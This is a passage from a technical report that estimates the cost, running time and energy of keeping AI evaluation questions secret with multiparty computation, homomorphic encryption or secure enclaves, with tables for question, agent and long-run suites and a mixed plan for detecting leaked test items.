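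In a mixture-of-experts model run under MPC or FHE, the choice of expert depends on hidden data. If the developer's server uses only the chosen expert's weights, it learns which expert each token went to. *CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) warns that this can reveal sensitive information about the input. The risk is greater in an evaluation because the developer knows its own experts and can run any text through them to compare the pattern. Computing every expert and secretly keeping the right result hides the choice, but loses the computational savings of running only the chosen expert.

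Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecMoE*, measured a method that lets the server run only the chosen expert without knowing which one it is. The two parties first compute a secret list with a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for every other. The client encrypts its share of the list and sends it to the server. The server multiplies each expert's weights by the matching encrypted entry and adds up the results. This gives it an encrypted copy of the chosen expert's weights, which it uses to run that expert.

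Shen and colleagues compared this with BumbleBee, an earlier system that computes every expert. The table shows their results on a local network for Switch-Base, which reaches 7 billion parameters with 128 experts per layer. The input was eight tokens long.

| Experts per layer | Computing every expert | Hidden selection |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.9 min, 6.0 GB | 7.4 min, 2.1 GB |
| 64 | 15.8 min, 10.0 GB | 7.9 min, 2.2 GB |
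| 128 | 32.3 min, 19.1 GB | 12.1 min, 2.9 GB |

Hidden selection is 2.7 times as fast with 128 experts, far less than the 128-fold saving in expert computation possible with clear text. The server still has to multiply every expert's weights by an encrypted number, then multiply encrypted weights by encrypted text, which takes longer than using plain weights. The model also used only one expert per token, while many current models use several. Shen and colleagues did not test 256 or more experts because their machines ran out of memory.

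CryptoMoE hides the routing by balancing the load across experts. On three models of 6.9 to 16.4 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues cut running time by a factor of 2.8 to 3.5 and traffic by a factor of 3 to 6 compared with a dense baseline, with little loss of accuracy. Balancing should be easier in a large batch, which has enough tokens to spread across the experts, so the method suits written questions better than a few long agent runs.

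*CipherGenome* (2026) tests encrypted experts on a 15.1-billion-parameter genome model. Outside servers process the experts' matrix multiplications in encrypted form, and padding keeps the servers' ability to infer anything from the routing near chance. But the system's weights are public, so it would protect an evaluator's questions but not a developer's model.

GLM-5.1, the largest model in the enclave benchmarks, is 45 times the size of the largest model in these tests. For a rough estimate at frontier scale, suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 40 billion per token. Its arithmetic would be 5 times that of Llama-3-8B if hiding the choice of experts took no extra work, and 125 times if the parties computed every expert. The threefold saving that both groups measured would reduce the 125-fold figure to about 40, the same as the central estimate for the dense 405-billion-parameter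 model.

### Long transcripts

Most of the secure runs described so far used inputs of 8 to 512 tokens, and the longest used about 8,000. Agents may work with hundreds of thousands of tokens. The difference matters because attention compares every new token with all the earlier ones.

Ma and colleagues measured GPT-2's traffic at 128, 256 and 512 tokens. With n for the number of tokens, their results fit a simple formula almost exactly:

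traffic per party in gigabytes ≈ 0.0052 × n + 0.0000070 × n².

The first term covers the work done on each token separately, and the second covers attention. The same form fits their five results for BERT-Base, with nearly the same first coefficient and twice the second. The doubling is expected because BERT compares every token with all the others, while GPT-2 compares each token only with earlier ones.

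The formula implies that a token generated after n others needs about 0.0052 + 0.000014 × n gigabytes of traffic per party. Attention accounts for more than half of this traffic once the text is about 370 tokens long. At 50,000 tokens, each new token would need 0.7 gigabytes per party, 137 times as much as at the start.

Llama-3-8B has 7.1 times as many attention heads across all its layers as GPT-2, and its number of layers multiplied by its width is 14.2 times as large. By the same calculation, it needs about 5 gigabytes per generated token at 50,000 tokens, compared with 0.07 gigabytes for a very short text. At $0.02 per gigabyte, each token costs each party 10 cents. The exact figure is uncertain because it extrapolates a hundredfold beyond the measured lengths, but a cost per token from a 128-token test is clearly far too low for an agent.

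Longer texts increase the number of round trips only slightly. The knockout tournament that finds the largest attention score takes 7 rounds for 128 tokens and 17 for 128,000.

Under FHE, memory becomes a problem even sooner. Cachemir's encrypted cache for a 50,000-token transcript would exceed the memory of ten H100s. Softmax also becomes harder to approximate. In Themis, the polynomial for the first normalisation step may in theory have to cover values from 1/n to n, where n is the number of scores. Fan and colleagues found that the values they observed covered a narrower range, but they tested only short texts.

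The server can process any public part of the text without encryption. Fan and colleagues list a system that ran Llama-2-7B on a 4,096-token input in 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090s, with only the last 128 tokens encrypted. An evaluator could use this for a long public manual followed by a secret question. It would help less with agent evaluations, because everything an agent writes or receives after reading a secret task may reveal something about that task.

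An evaluator could also have the agent condense its history more often. Keeping the transcript near 5,000 tokens instead of 50,000 would cut attention traffic about tenfold. But condensing might drop details the agent needs, and the test would then underestimate what the model can do.

### Will faster chips close the gap?

Chips have historically improved faster than long-distance networks, so Huang and colleagues projected how their BERT-Base results on the medium wide-area link would change if computing improved up to 100 times more than communication. FHE gained the most. Function secret sharing soon became the slowest option when its offline phase was included, because faster chips do not speed up key delivery. But its online phase alone stayed faster than FHE even at the 100-fold ratio.

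The same data give a rough estimate of how much faster chips would have to be for FHE to match share conversion. On the medium link, share conversion takes about 7.1 seconds per input in a large batch, compared with 2.2 on the fast local network. The difference of about 4.9 seconds is communication time, which better chips cannot remove. FHE takes 149 seconds, so it would match share conversion if both ran on chips about 30 times as fast. TurboFHE takes 15 seconds on an H100 and would need less than a threefold improvement, although this comparison gives FHE the newer GPU.

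TurboFHE ran Llama-3-8B 1.66 times as fast on an H100 as on an A100, and NVIDIA released those chips about two years apart. At that rate, about 29 percent a year, a hundredfold speedup from ordinary GPUs would take 18 years.

### Custom chips for homomorphic encryption

Chips designed for FHE could shorten this wait. Several research groups have published designs, with very large speedups in simulation. Huang and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that, to their knowledge, none of these chips was commercially available yet.

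Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System*, tested one of the best-known designs, Sharp, in its developers' simulator. The simulated Sharp classified an image with the small network ResNet-20 in 99 milliseconds, while a real A100 took 4.9 seconds. This 49-fold lead assumes that the evaluation keys and other data are always ready on the chip.

That assumption is difficult to meet because the designs have a few hundred megabytes of fast on-chip memory, while the keys for ResNet-20 alone exceed 5 gigabytes. The same task took 2.6 times as long when Sharp had to fetch each key from the memory beside the chip, 26.5 times as long when it fetched them from a local disk, and 132 times as long from a disk over the network. The worst slowdown was 357-fold, for a program that trains a simple classifier. GPUs slowed by at most a factor of 22, because they compute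 more slowly and so need less data per second.

An evaluation is easier than the shared cloud service that Chen and colleagues had in mind because it has only one client, so a single set of keys could stay in the memory beside the chip. But a language model needs 10 to 50 gigabytes of keys, as well as encoded weights and a growing cache. Using several chips doesn't necessarily solve this. With keys in nearby memory and an ordinary fast network between machines, 32 simulated Sharp chips were six times slower than one because they spent most of their time exchanging data.

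The 49-fold figure is therefore not a safe discount on the cost of a suite. A reliable price would require timing a full language model on a manufactured chip, including all its data transfers.

### Improvement against the growth of suites

By the UK AI Security Institute's estimates, tokens per agent task would have to grow 3.5- to 5.9-fold a year to keep up with the length of tasks models can complete. If GPUs speed up by 29 percent a year, secure-computation software would have to become 2.7 to 4.6 times as fast each year to keep the running time of an agent suite constant, even if the models did not grow.

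Only encrypted prompt reading has recently improved by more than that. Agents also have to generate text, and the latest gain for generation under FHE was about twofold at most. MPC has improved more slowly on large models. FuseFSS appeared two years after Sigma and is only slightly faster on Llama-3.1-8B.

Written questions are a better prospect because a set of 5,000 questions does not have to grow as models improve. If the tested model stayed the same size, every gain in hardware or software would lower the cost of running the questions.

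## Time, energy and money for three suites

GPU rental prices changed from week to week in late 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B200 at $9.52 an hour and an H100 at $2.95 on November 28. H100 prices also differ between completed and advertised rentals. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. For cheaper cards, Mills's *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (2026) lists $1.38 for an A100 and $2.19 for an RTX PRO 6000.

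The estimates below use these prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| A100 | $1.38 per hour |
| H100 | $2.95 per hour |
| B200, with or without an enclave | $9.52 per hour |
| Single-GPU machine in the study by Huang and colleagues | $0.001 per second ($3.60 per hour) |
| Data transfer | $0.02 per gigabyte |
| Port for a link of 50 gigabytes per second | $0.0236 per second ($85 per hour) |
| Storage | about $50 per terabyte per month |
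| Electricity (assumed, and already part of the rent) | $0.10 per kilowatt-hour |

The last five rows, apart from electricity, come from the Amazon prices that Huang and colleagues collected in 2025. Their machine rate is for an older type of server and is now higher than the market price of an H100. The small-model estimates still use it so that they match the study. The table prices an enclave at the ordinary GPU rate. A cloud provider might charge a premium, but doubling the rate would add only about $600 to the question suite.

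For the clear-text baseline, *The 1/W Law* (2026) models Llama-3.1-70B on servers with eight GPUs. It gives 20.93 tokens per second per watt on B200s, but this appears to divide the output of eight GPUs by the power of one. If the power of all eight is counted, a token takes about 0.4 joules on B200s and 1.1 on H100s. Based on the same data, a B200 server produces about 13,000 tokens per second, costing $1.63 per million tokens at current rent.

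That is a cautious baseline. Erdil calculated a cost of $0.27 per million tokens for a model of the same size on H100s, with 8-bit weights and speculative decoding. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of self-hosted open models at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens on fully used hardware.

### Why money and energy give different rankings

Huang and colleagues published their cost and energy results only as bar charts of relative values, so the absolute figures have to be calculated from their timings, prices and power readings. Under FHE, one BERT-Base pass over 128 tokens takes 149 seconds, so a million tokens take 1.16 million seconds and cost about $1,160. The machine draws 274 watts, of which 250 go to the GPU and 24 to a nearly idle processor, memory and network card, so it uses 89 kilowatt-hours per million tokens.

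The MPC estimate starts with how much data the parties send. With share conversion, a pass in a large batch takes 7.1 seconds on the medium wide-area link and 3.6 seconds on the fast one. Both links have the same delay, so nearly all of the difference is the time it takes to send the data at 1 gigabyte per second. The same calculation for the other networks gives 3.6 to 4.2 gigabytes, or about 4 gigabytes per pass.

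The table compares the three techniques on the medium link, per million tokens. The function secret sharing column includes the dealer's machine.

| | Share conversion | Function secret sharing | FHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent | 31 TB | 158 TB | very little |
| Money | $740 | $3,700 | $1,160 |
| Energy used by the machines | 4 kWh | 10 kWh | 89 kWh |
| Energy used by the network | 7 kWh | 37 kWh | almost none |

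Under MPC, data transfer makes up about 85 percent of the bill for both protocols. Function secret sharing costs five times as much as share conversion because it sends five times as much data. The keys for function secret sharing also get larger as the model does. Ma and colleagues measured 37.1 gigabytes of keys for one 128-token pass of BERT-Large. At that rate, sending the keys for a million tokens would cost about $5,800, or $7,600 with Sigma's larger keys.

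Energy use, by contrast, depends mainly on GPU work. A dollar's worth of time on a busy FHE machine (1,000 seconds) uses 274 kilojoules, about six times the 43 or so kilojoules used by a dollar's worth of traffic (50 gigabytes). In the study, FHE used the most energy in most settings, and share conversion consistently used the least. The main exception was the slow link, where function secret sharing used more than FHE because its machines had to stay on while the keys arrived.

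Adding network energy, which the study leaves out of its charts, raises the total for share conversion from 4 to 11 kilowatt-hours but does not change the ranking. The figure of 850 joules per gigabyte for network energy comes from two papers from 2011 and 2015, so the true value may be lower today.

Storage matters only if the parties stockpile keys. Even with FuseFSS's smaller keys, the question suite on BERT-Base would need about 6.7 petabytes of keys. Sending them would cost $134,000, and storing them for one month about $340,000. A dealer should therefore deliver keys shortly before the parties use them.

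Newer FHE software changes how the methods rank on cost. At the running time You et al. measured on an H100, a million tokens cost $96 and take 23 kilowatt-hours. That makes FHE much cheaper than share conversion for reading text, though it still uses about twice the energy.

### Totals at the size of BERT-Base

The first set of totals uses BERT-Base, the largest language model on which one team has timed both MPC and FHE under the same conditions. Here are two cells in full. For the question suite under MPC, with share conversion on one pair of GPUs:

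duration = 62.5 million tokens ÷ (0.14 passes per second × 128 tokens) = 3.5 million seconds = 40 days

money = 2 machines × 3.5 million seconds × $0.001 + 1.95 million gigabytes × $0.02 = $7,000 + $39,000 = $46,000

energy = 240 kWh for the machines + 460 kWh for the network = 700 kWh

For the same suite under FHE on one GPU:

duration = 62.5 million tokens ÷ 128 × 149 seconds = 73 million seconds = 2.3 years

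money = 73 million seconds × $0.001 = $73,000

energy = 73 million seconds × 274 watts = 5,500 kWh

The clear-text rows use *Cerium*'s timing of 0.005 seconds for an unencrypted pass on one B200. The enclave rows add 20 percent to that time, a cautious figure for an untuned system.

| Suite | Option | Duration | Energy | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Clear text, 1 GPU | 41 minutes | 0.7 kWh | $6 |
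| Question | Enclave, 1 GPU | 49 minutes | 0.7 kWh | $8 |
| Question | MPC, 1 pair | 40 days | 700 kWh | $46,000 |
| Question | FHE, 1 GPU | 2.3 years | 5,500 kWh | $73,000 |
| Agent | Clear text, 1 GPU | 2.7 hours | 3 kWh | $26 |
| Agent | Enclave, 1 GPU | 3.3 hours | 3 kWh | $31 |
| Agent | MPC, 1 pair | 8 months | 2,900 kWh | $200,000 |
| Agent | FHE, 1 GPU | 9 years | 22,000 kWh | $290,000 |
| Long-run | Clear text, 1 GPU | 24 hours | 24 kWh | $230 |
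| Long-run | Enclave, 1 GPU | 29 hours | 25 kWh | $270 |
| Long-run | MPC, 1 pair | 28 years | 37,000 kWh | $3.2 million |
| Long-run | FHE, 1 GPU | 81 years | 190,000 kWh | $2.6 million |

For the agent and long-run suites, the longest run sets the MPC duration. The parties pay rent while they wait for messages, and 28 years of rent makes MPC more expensive than FHE for the long-run suite.

A faster link, at 50 gigabytes per second, would let one pair finish the question suite in 20 days instead of 40, but the port would cost $41,000 over that time, nearly doubling the bill.

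The FHE rows are far too low for a model that generates answers, because they are based on BERT-Base, which only processes input. Kanpak and Unat measured 544 seconds per generated token for GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers and the same width as BERT-Base. At that speed, the 50 million generated tokens in the question suite would cost $22 million instead of tens of thousands of dollars. Processing a prompt took 4,630 seconds, but this would add only $95,000 because the suite has just 25,000 prompts. MPC has no such gap in a large batch, where the traffic per token is about the same for input and output.

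### Totals for a frontier model

The second set of totals is for a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. For clear text and the enclave, the baseline for the 70-billion-parameter model grows in proportion to the parameters. A server with eight B200s then produces about 2,240 tokens per second and uses 2.2 joules per token. With 4 percent overhead for long written answers, the question suite in an enclave works out as follows:

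duration = 62.5 million tokens ÷ 2,240 per second × 1.04 = 29,000 seconds = 8.1 hours

money = 8.1 hours × 8 GPUs × $9.52 = $610

energy = 62.5 million tokens × 2.2 joules = 38 kWh

The agent and long-run suites use 11 percent overhead. The energy figures stay close to clear text, in line with Asad and Grunseid's measurements.

The number of layers times the width is 224 times as large in the 405-billion-parameter model as in BERT-Base. MPC traffic per token therefore rises from 0.031 to 7 gigabytes, which costs 14 cents. Computing time rises by a factor of 20 from BERT-Base to Llama-3-8B in large batches, and by another factor of 40 from there to 405 billion parameters. Each party computes for about 14 seconds per token and spends another 7 seconds on communication at 1 gigabyte per second. Machine rental brings the total to 18 cents per token.

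For FHE, the factor of 40 applies to the Llama-3-8B timings. Reading a token takes about 30 seconds on an H100 and costs 2.4 cents. Generating one takes about 65 minutes on an A100 and costs $1.49. The energy figures assume the GPUs run at their rated maximums, 700 watts for the H100 and 400 watts for the A100.

The ranges in the table allow for a 2.5-fold error in either direction for computing and a 1.5-fold error for MPC traffic. The MPC and FHE rows assume 1,000 GPUs and enough memory, and the other rows assume one server with eight B200s. None of the rows include staff or setup.

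| Suite | Option | Duration | Energy | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Clear text | 8 hours | 38 kWh | $590 |
| Question | Enclave | 8 hours | 38 kWh | $610 |
| Question | MPC | 6–10 weeks | 250 MWh (130–520) | $11 million (7–19) |
| Question | FHE | 6 years (2.5–15) | 22,000 MWh (9,000–54,000) | $75 million (30–190) |
| Agent | Clear text | 31 hours | 150 kWh | $2,400 |
| Agent | Enclave | 34 hours | 150 kWh | $2,600 |
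| Agent | MPC | 7 years | 1,000 MWh (500–2,100) | $45 million (28–75) |
| Agent | FHE | 15 years (6–38) | 55,000 MWh (22,000–140,000) | $190 million (76–470) |
| Long-run | Clear text | 11 days | 1.4 MWh | $21,000 |
| Long-run | Enclave | 13 days | 1.4 MWh | $23,000 |
| Long-run | MPC | 300 years | 8,900 MWh (4,600–18,000) | $400 million (250–660) |
| Long-run | FHE | 600 years (250–1,500) | 480,000 MWh (190,000–1,200,000) | $1.7 billion (0.7–4.2) |

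The clear-text total for the long-run suite is higher than the $4,400 implied by AISI's average spending, partly because early stopping lowered that average. Early stopping would reduce the totals in the other rows in the same way.

The agent and long-run rows for MPC and FHE are lower bounds, because they use the cost per token for short texts. With transcripts of 50,000 tokens, attention alone would add more than 150 gigabytes of MPC traffic per new token. The agent suite would then cost roughly $800 million instead of $45 million.

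An independent projection gives similar orders of magnitude. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems and extrapolated four of them to 405 billion parameters. For FHE, they project 44 minutes per token on four A100s with 32 queries in a batch, or about three GPU-hours, compared with 65 minutes here. For function secret sharing, they project 4.9 terabytes of keys per 128-token pass, or 38 gigabytes per token. At that rate, sending the keys for the question suite alone would cost $48 million.

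Das and colleagues tested their projections by assuming that cost grows with the parameter count raised to a power between 0.8 and 1.2. Going from 8 to 405 billion parameters then multiplies the cost by 23 to 111, close to the range of 16 to 100 used here. They also found that only one of 1,891 pairs of systems had directly comparable published results. A two- or threefold difference between an MPC row and an FHE row is therefore too small to decide between them. For the question suite, both differ from the enclave by a factor of more than ten thousand.

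### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the central estimates for the frontier model and changes one assumption in each row.

| Suite and assumption | MPC | FHE |
|---|---|---|
| Question suite, as above | $11 million | $75 million |
| One-letter answers | $2.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Transfer price four times as high | $38 million | $75 million |
| Flat-rate line, no charge per gigabyte | $2 million | $75 million |
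| Both parties in one guarded building | $2.2 million | $75 million |
| Agent suite, as above | $45 million | $190 million |
| Earlier text recomputed at every step | $450 million | $240 million |

Which cryptographic technique is cheaper depends on the share of tokens the model generates. An MPC token costs 18 cents whether the model reads or writes it, while an FHE token costs 2.4 cents to read and $1.49 to write. The two techniques cost the same when the model generates about 11 percent of the newly processed tokens. In the question suite it generates 80 percent, so MPC is much cheaper. With one-letter answers, the share falls to almost zero and FHE costs about an eighth as much as MPC.

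Without a key-value cache, the model has to recompute earlier text, so the agent suite processes 2.5 billion tokens instead of 250 million. The MPC bill grows tenfold, but the FHE bill grows by less than a third because the model only reads the extra tokens and doesn't generate them.

The transfer price is a commercial tariff and a poor guide to the cost of moving data. At Amazon's port fee, a constantly full link of 50 gigabytes per second costs $0.0005 per gigabyte, a fortieth of the charge by volume. If the two parties had their own line at that rate and enough machines to fill it, most of the MPC bill would disappear. However, the estimate of 4 gigabytes per BERT-Base pass may count only one direction. If it does, and the cloud provider charged for both, the MPC bill for the question suite would rise from $11 million to about $20 million.

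Putting both parties in one building also removes the transfer charge. With 100 pairs of GPUs, the question suite would take about 14 weeks, and guards for both cages would cost nearly $500,000 over that time. For a model the size of BERT-Base, moving into one building would save $39,000 in transfer charges but add about $60,000 for guards.

Using the highest H100 price quoted above instead of the lowest raises the cost of reading text under FHE by 29 percent, which is small compared with the error range for scaling.

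### A mixed plan

An evaluator could combine techniques to run all three suites, with public items in clear text, most secret items in an enclave, and a small set of secret questions with one-letter answers under homomorphic encryption. The table shows what this plan would cost for the frontier model, assuming that about half of the tasks and 60 percent of the questions are public.

| Where | Items | Computing cost |
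|---|---|---|
| Clear text | 3,000 questions, 100 agent tasks, 40 long tasks | $11,000 |
| Enclave | 1,800 questions, 100 agent tasks, 40 long tasks, 2 cyber ranges | $14,000 |
| FHE | 200 questions with one-letter answers | $2,400 ($1,000–6,100) |

The enclave part would take one server about eight days, or two servers about four. In the FHE part, the model processes each of the 200 questions once, 100,000 tokens in all, and the evaluator takes the answers from the decrypted scores. At 30 seconds per token, this takes about 820 H100-hours and 580 kilowatt-hours. Forty GPUs would finish in less than a day. The estimate assumes the time per token is the same for 500 tokens as for the 128 tested by You et al., which is probably somewhat optimistic.

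Running the same 200 questions under MPC would cost about $18,000 and require sending 700 terabytes. MPC might still be the better choice if the two sides already had a working MPC system and a cheap private line.

Staff costs are much higher than any of these amounts. Using the earlier estimates, staff for the clear-text and enclave parts would cost $325,000 to $925,000 the first time, including setup, and $55,000 to $85,000 on a repeat. The cryptographic part needs its own engineers to rebuild the model with polynomials and a suitable packing, then check its answers against the original. No one has done this for a frontier model. If it took 100 to 250 person-weeks at $6,000 each, it would add $600,000 to $1.5 million to the first evaluation, several hundred times the cost of the cryptographic computing. Engineers could reuse most of this work for a later model with the same architecture.

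For that money, the evaluator would get 200 questions that stay secret even if the enclave fails and exposes the other 1,800. To help detect a leak, the evaluator could also split a pool of 400 similar questions at random, run half under FHE and half in the enclave, and ask for one-letter answers in both. If a later model does much better on the enclave half, someone may have copied those questions and trained on them.

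With 200 questions on each side, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so the comparison would reveal only a large leak. The scores could also differ because the polynomials made the encrypted model less accurate, or because the developer ran a different model under encryption. Running some public questions with and without encryption first would help rule out these explanations, although a developer that recognised the public questions could still switch models for the secret ones.
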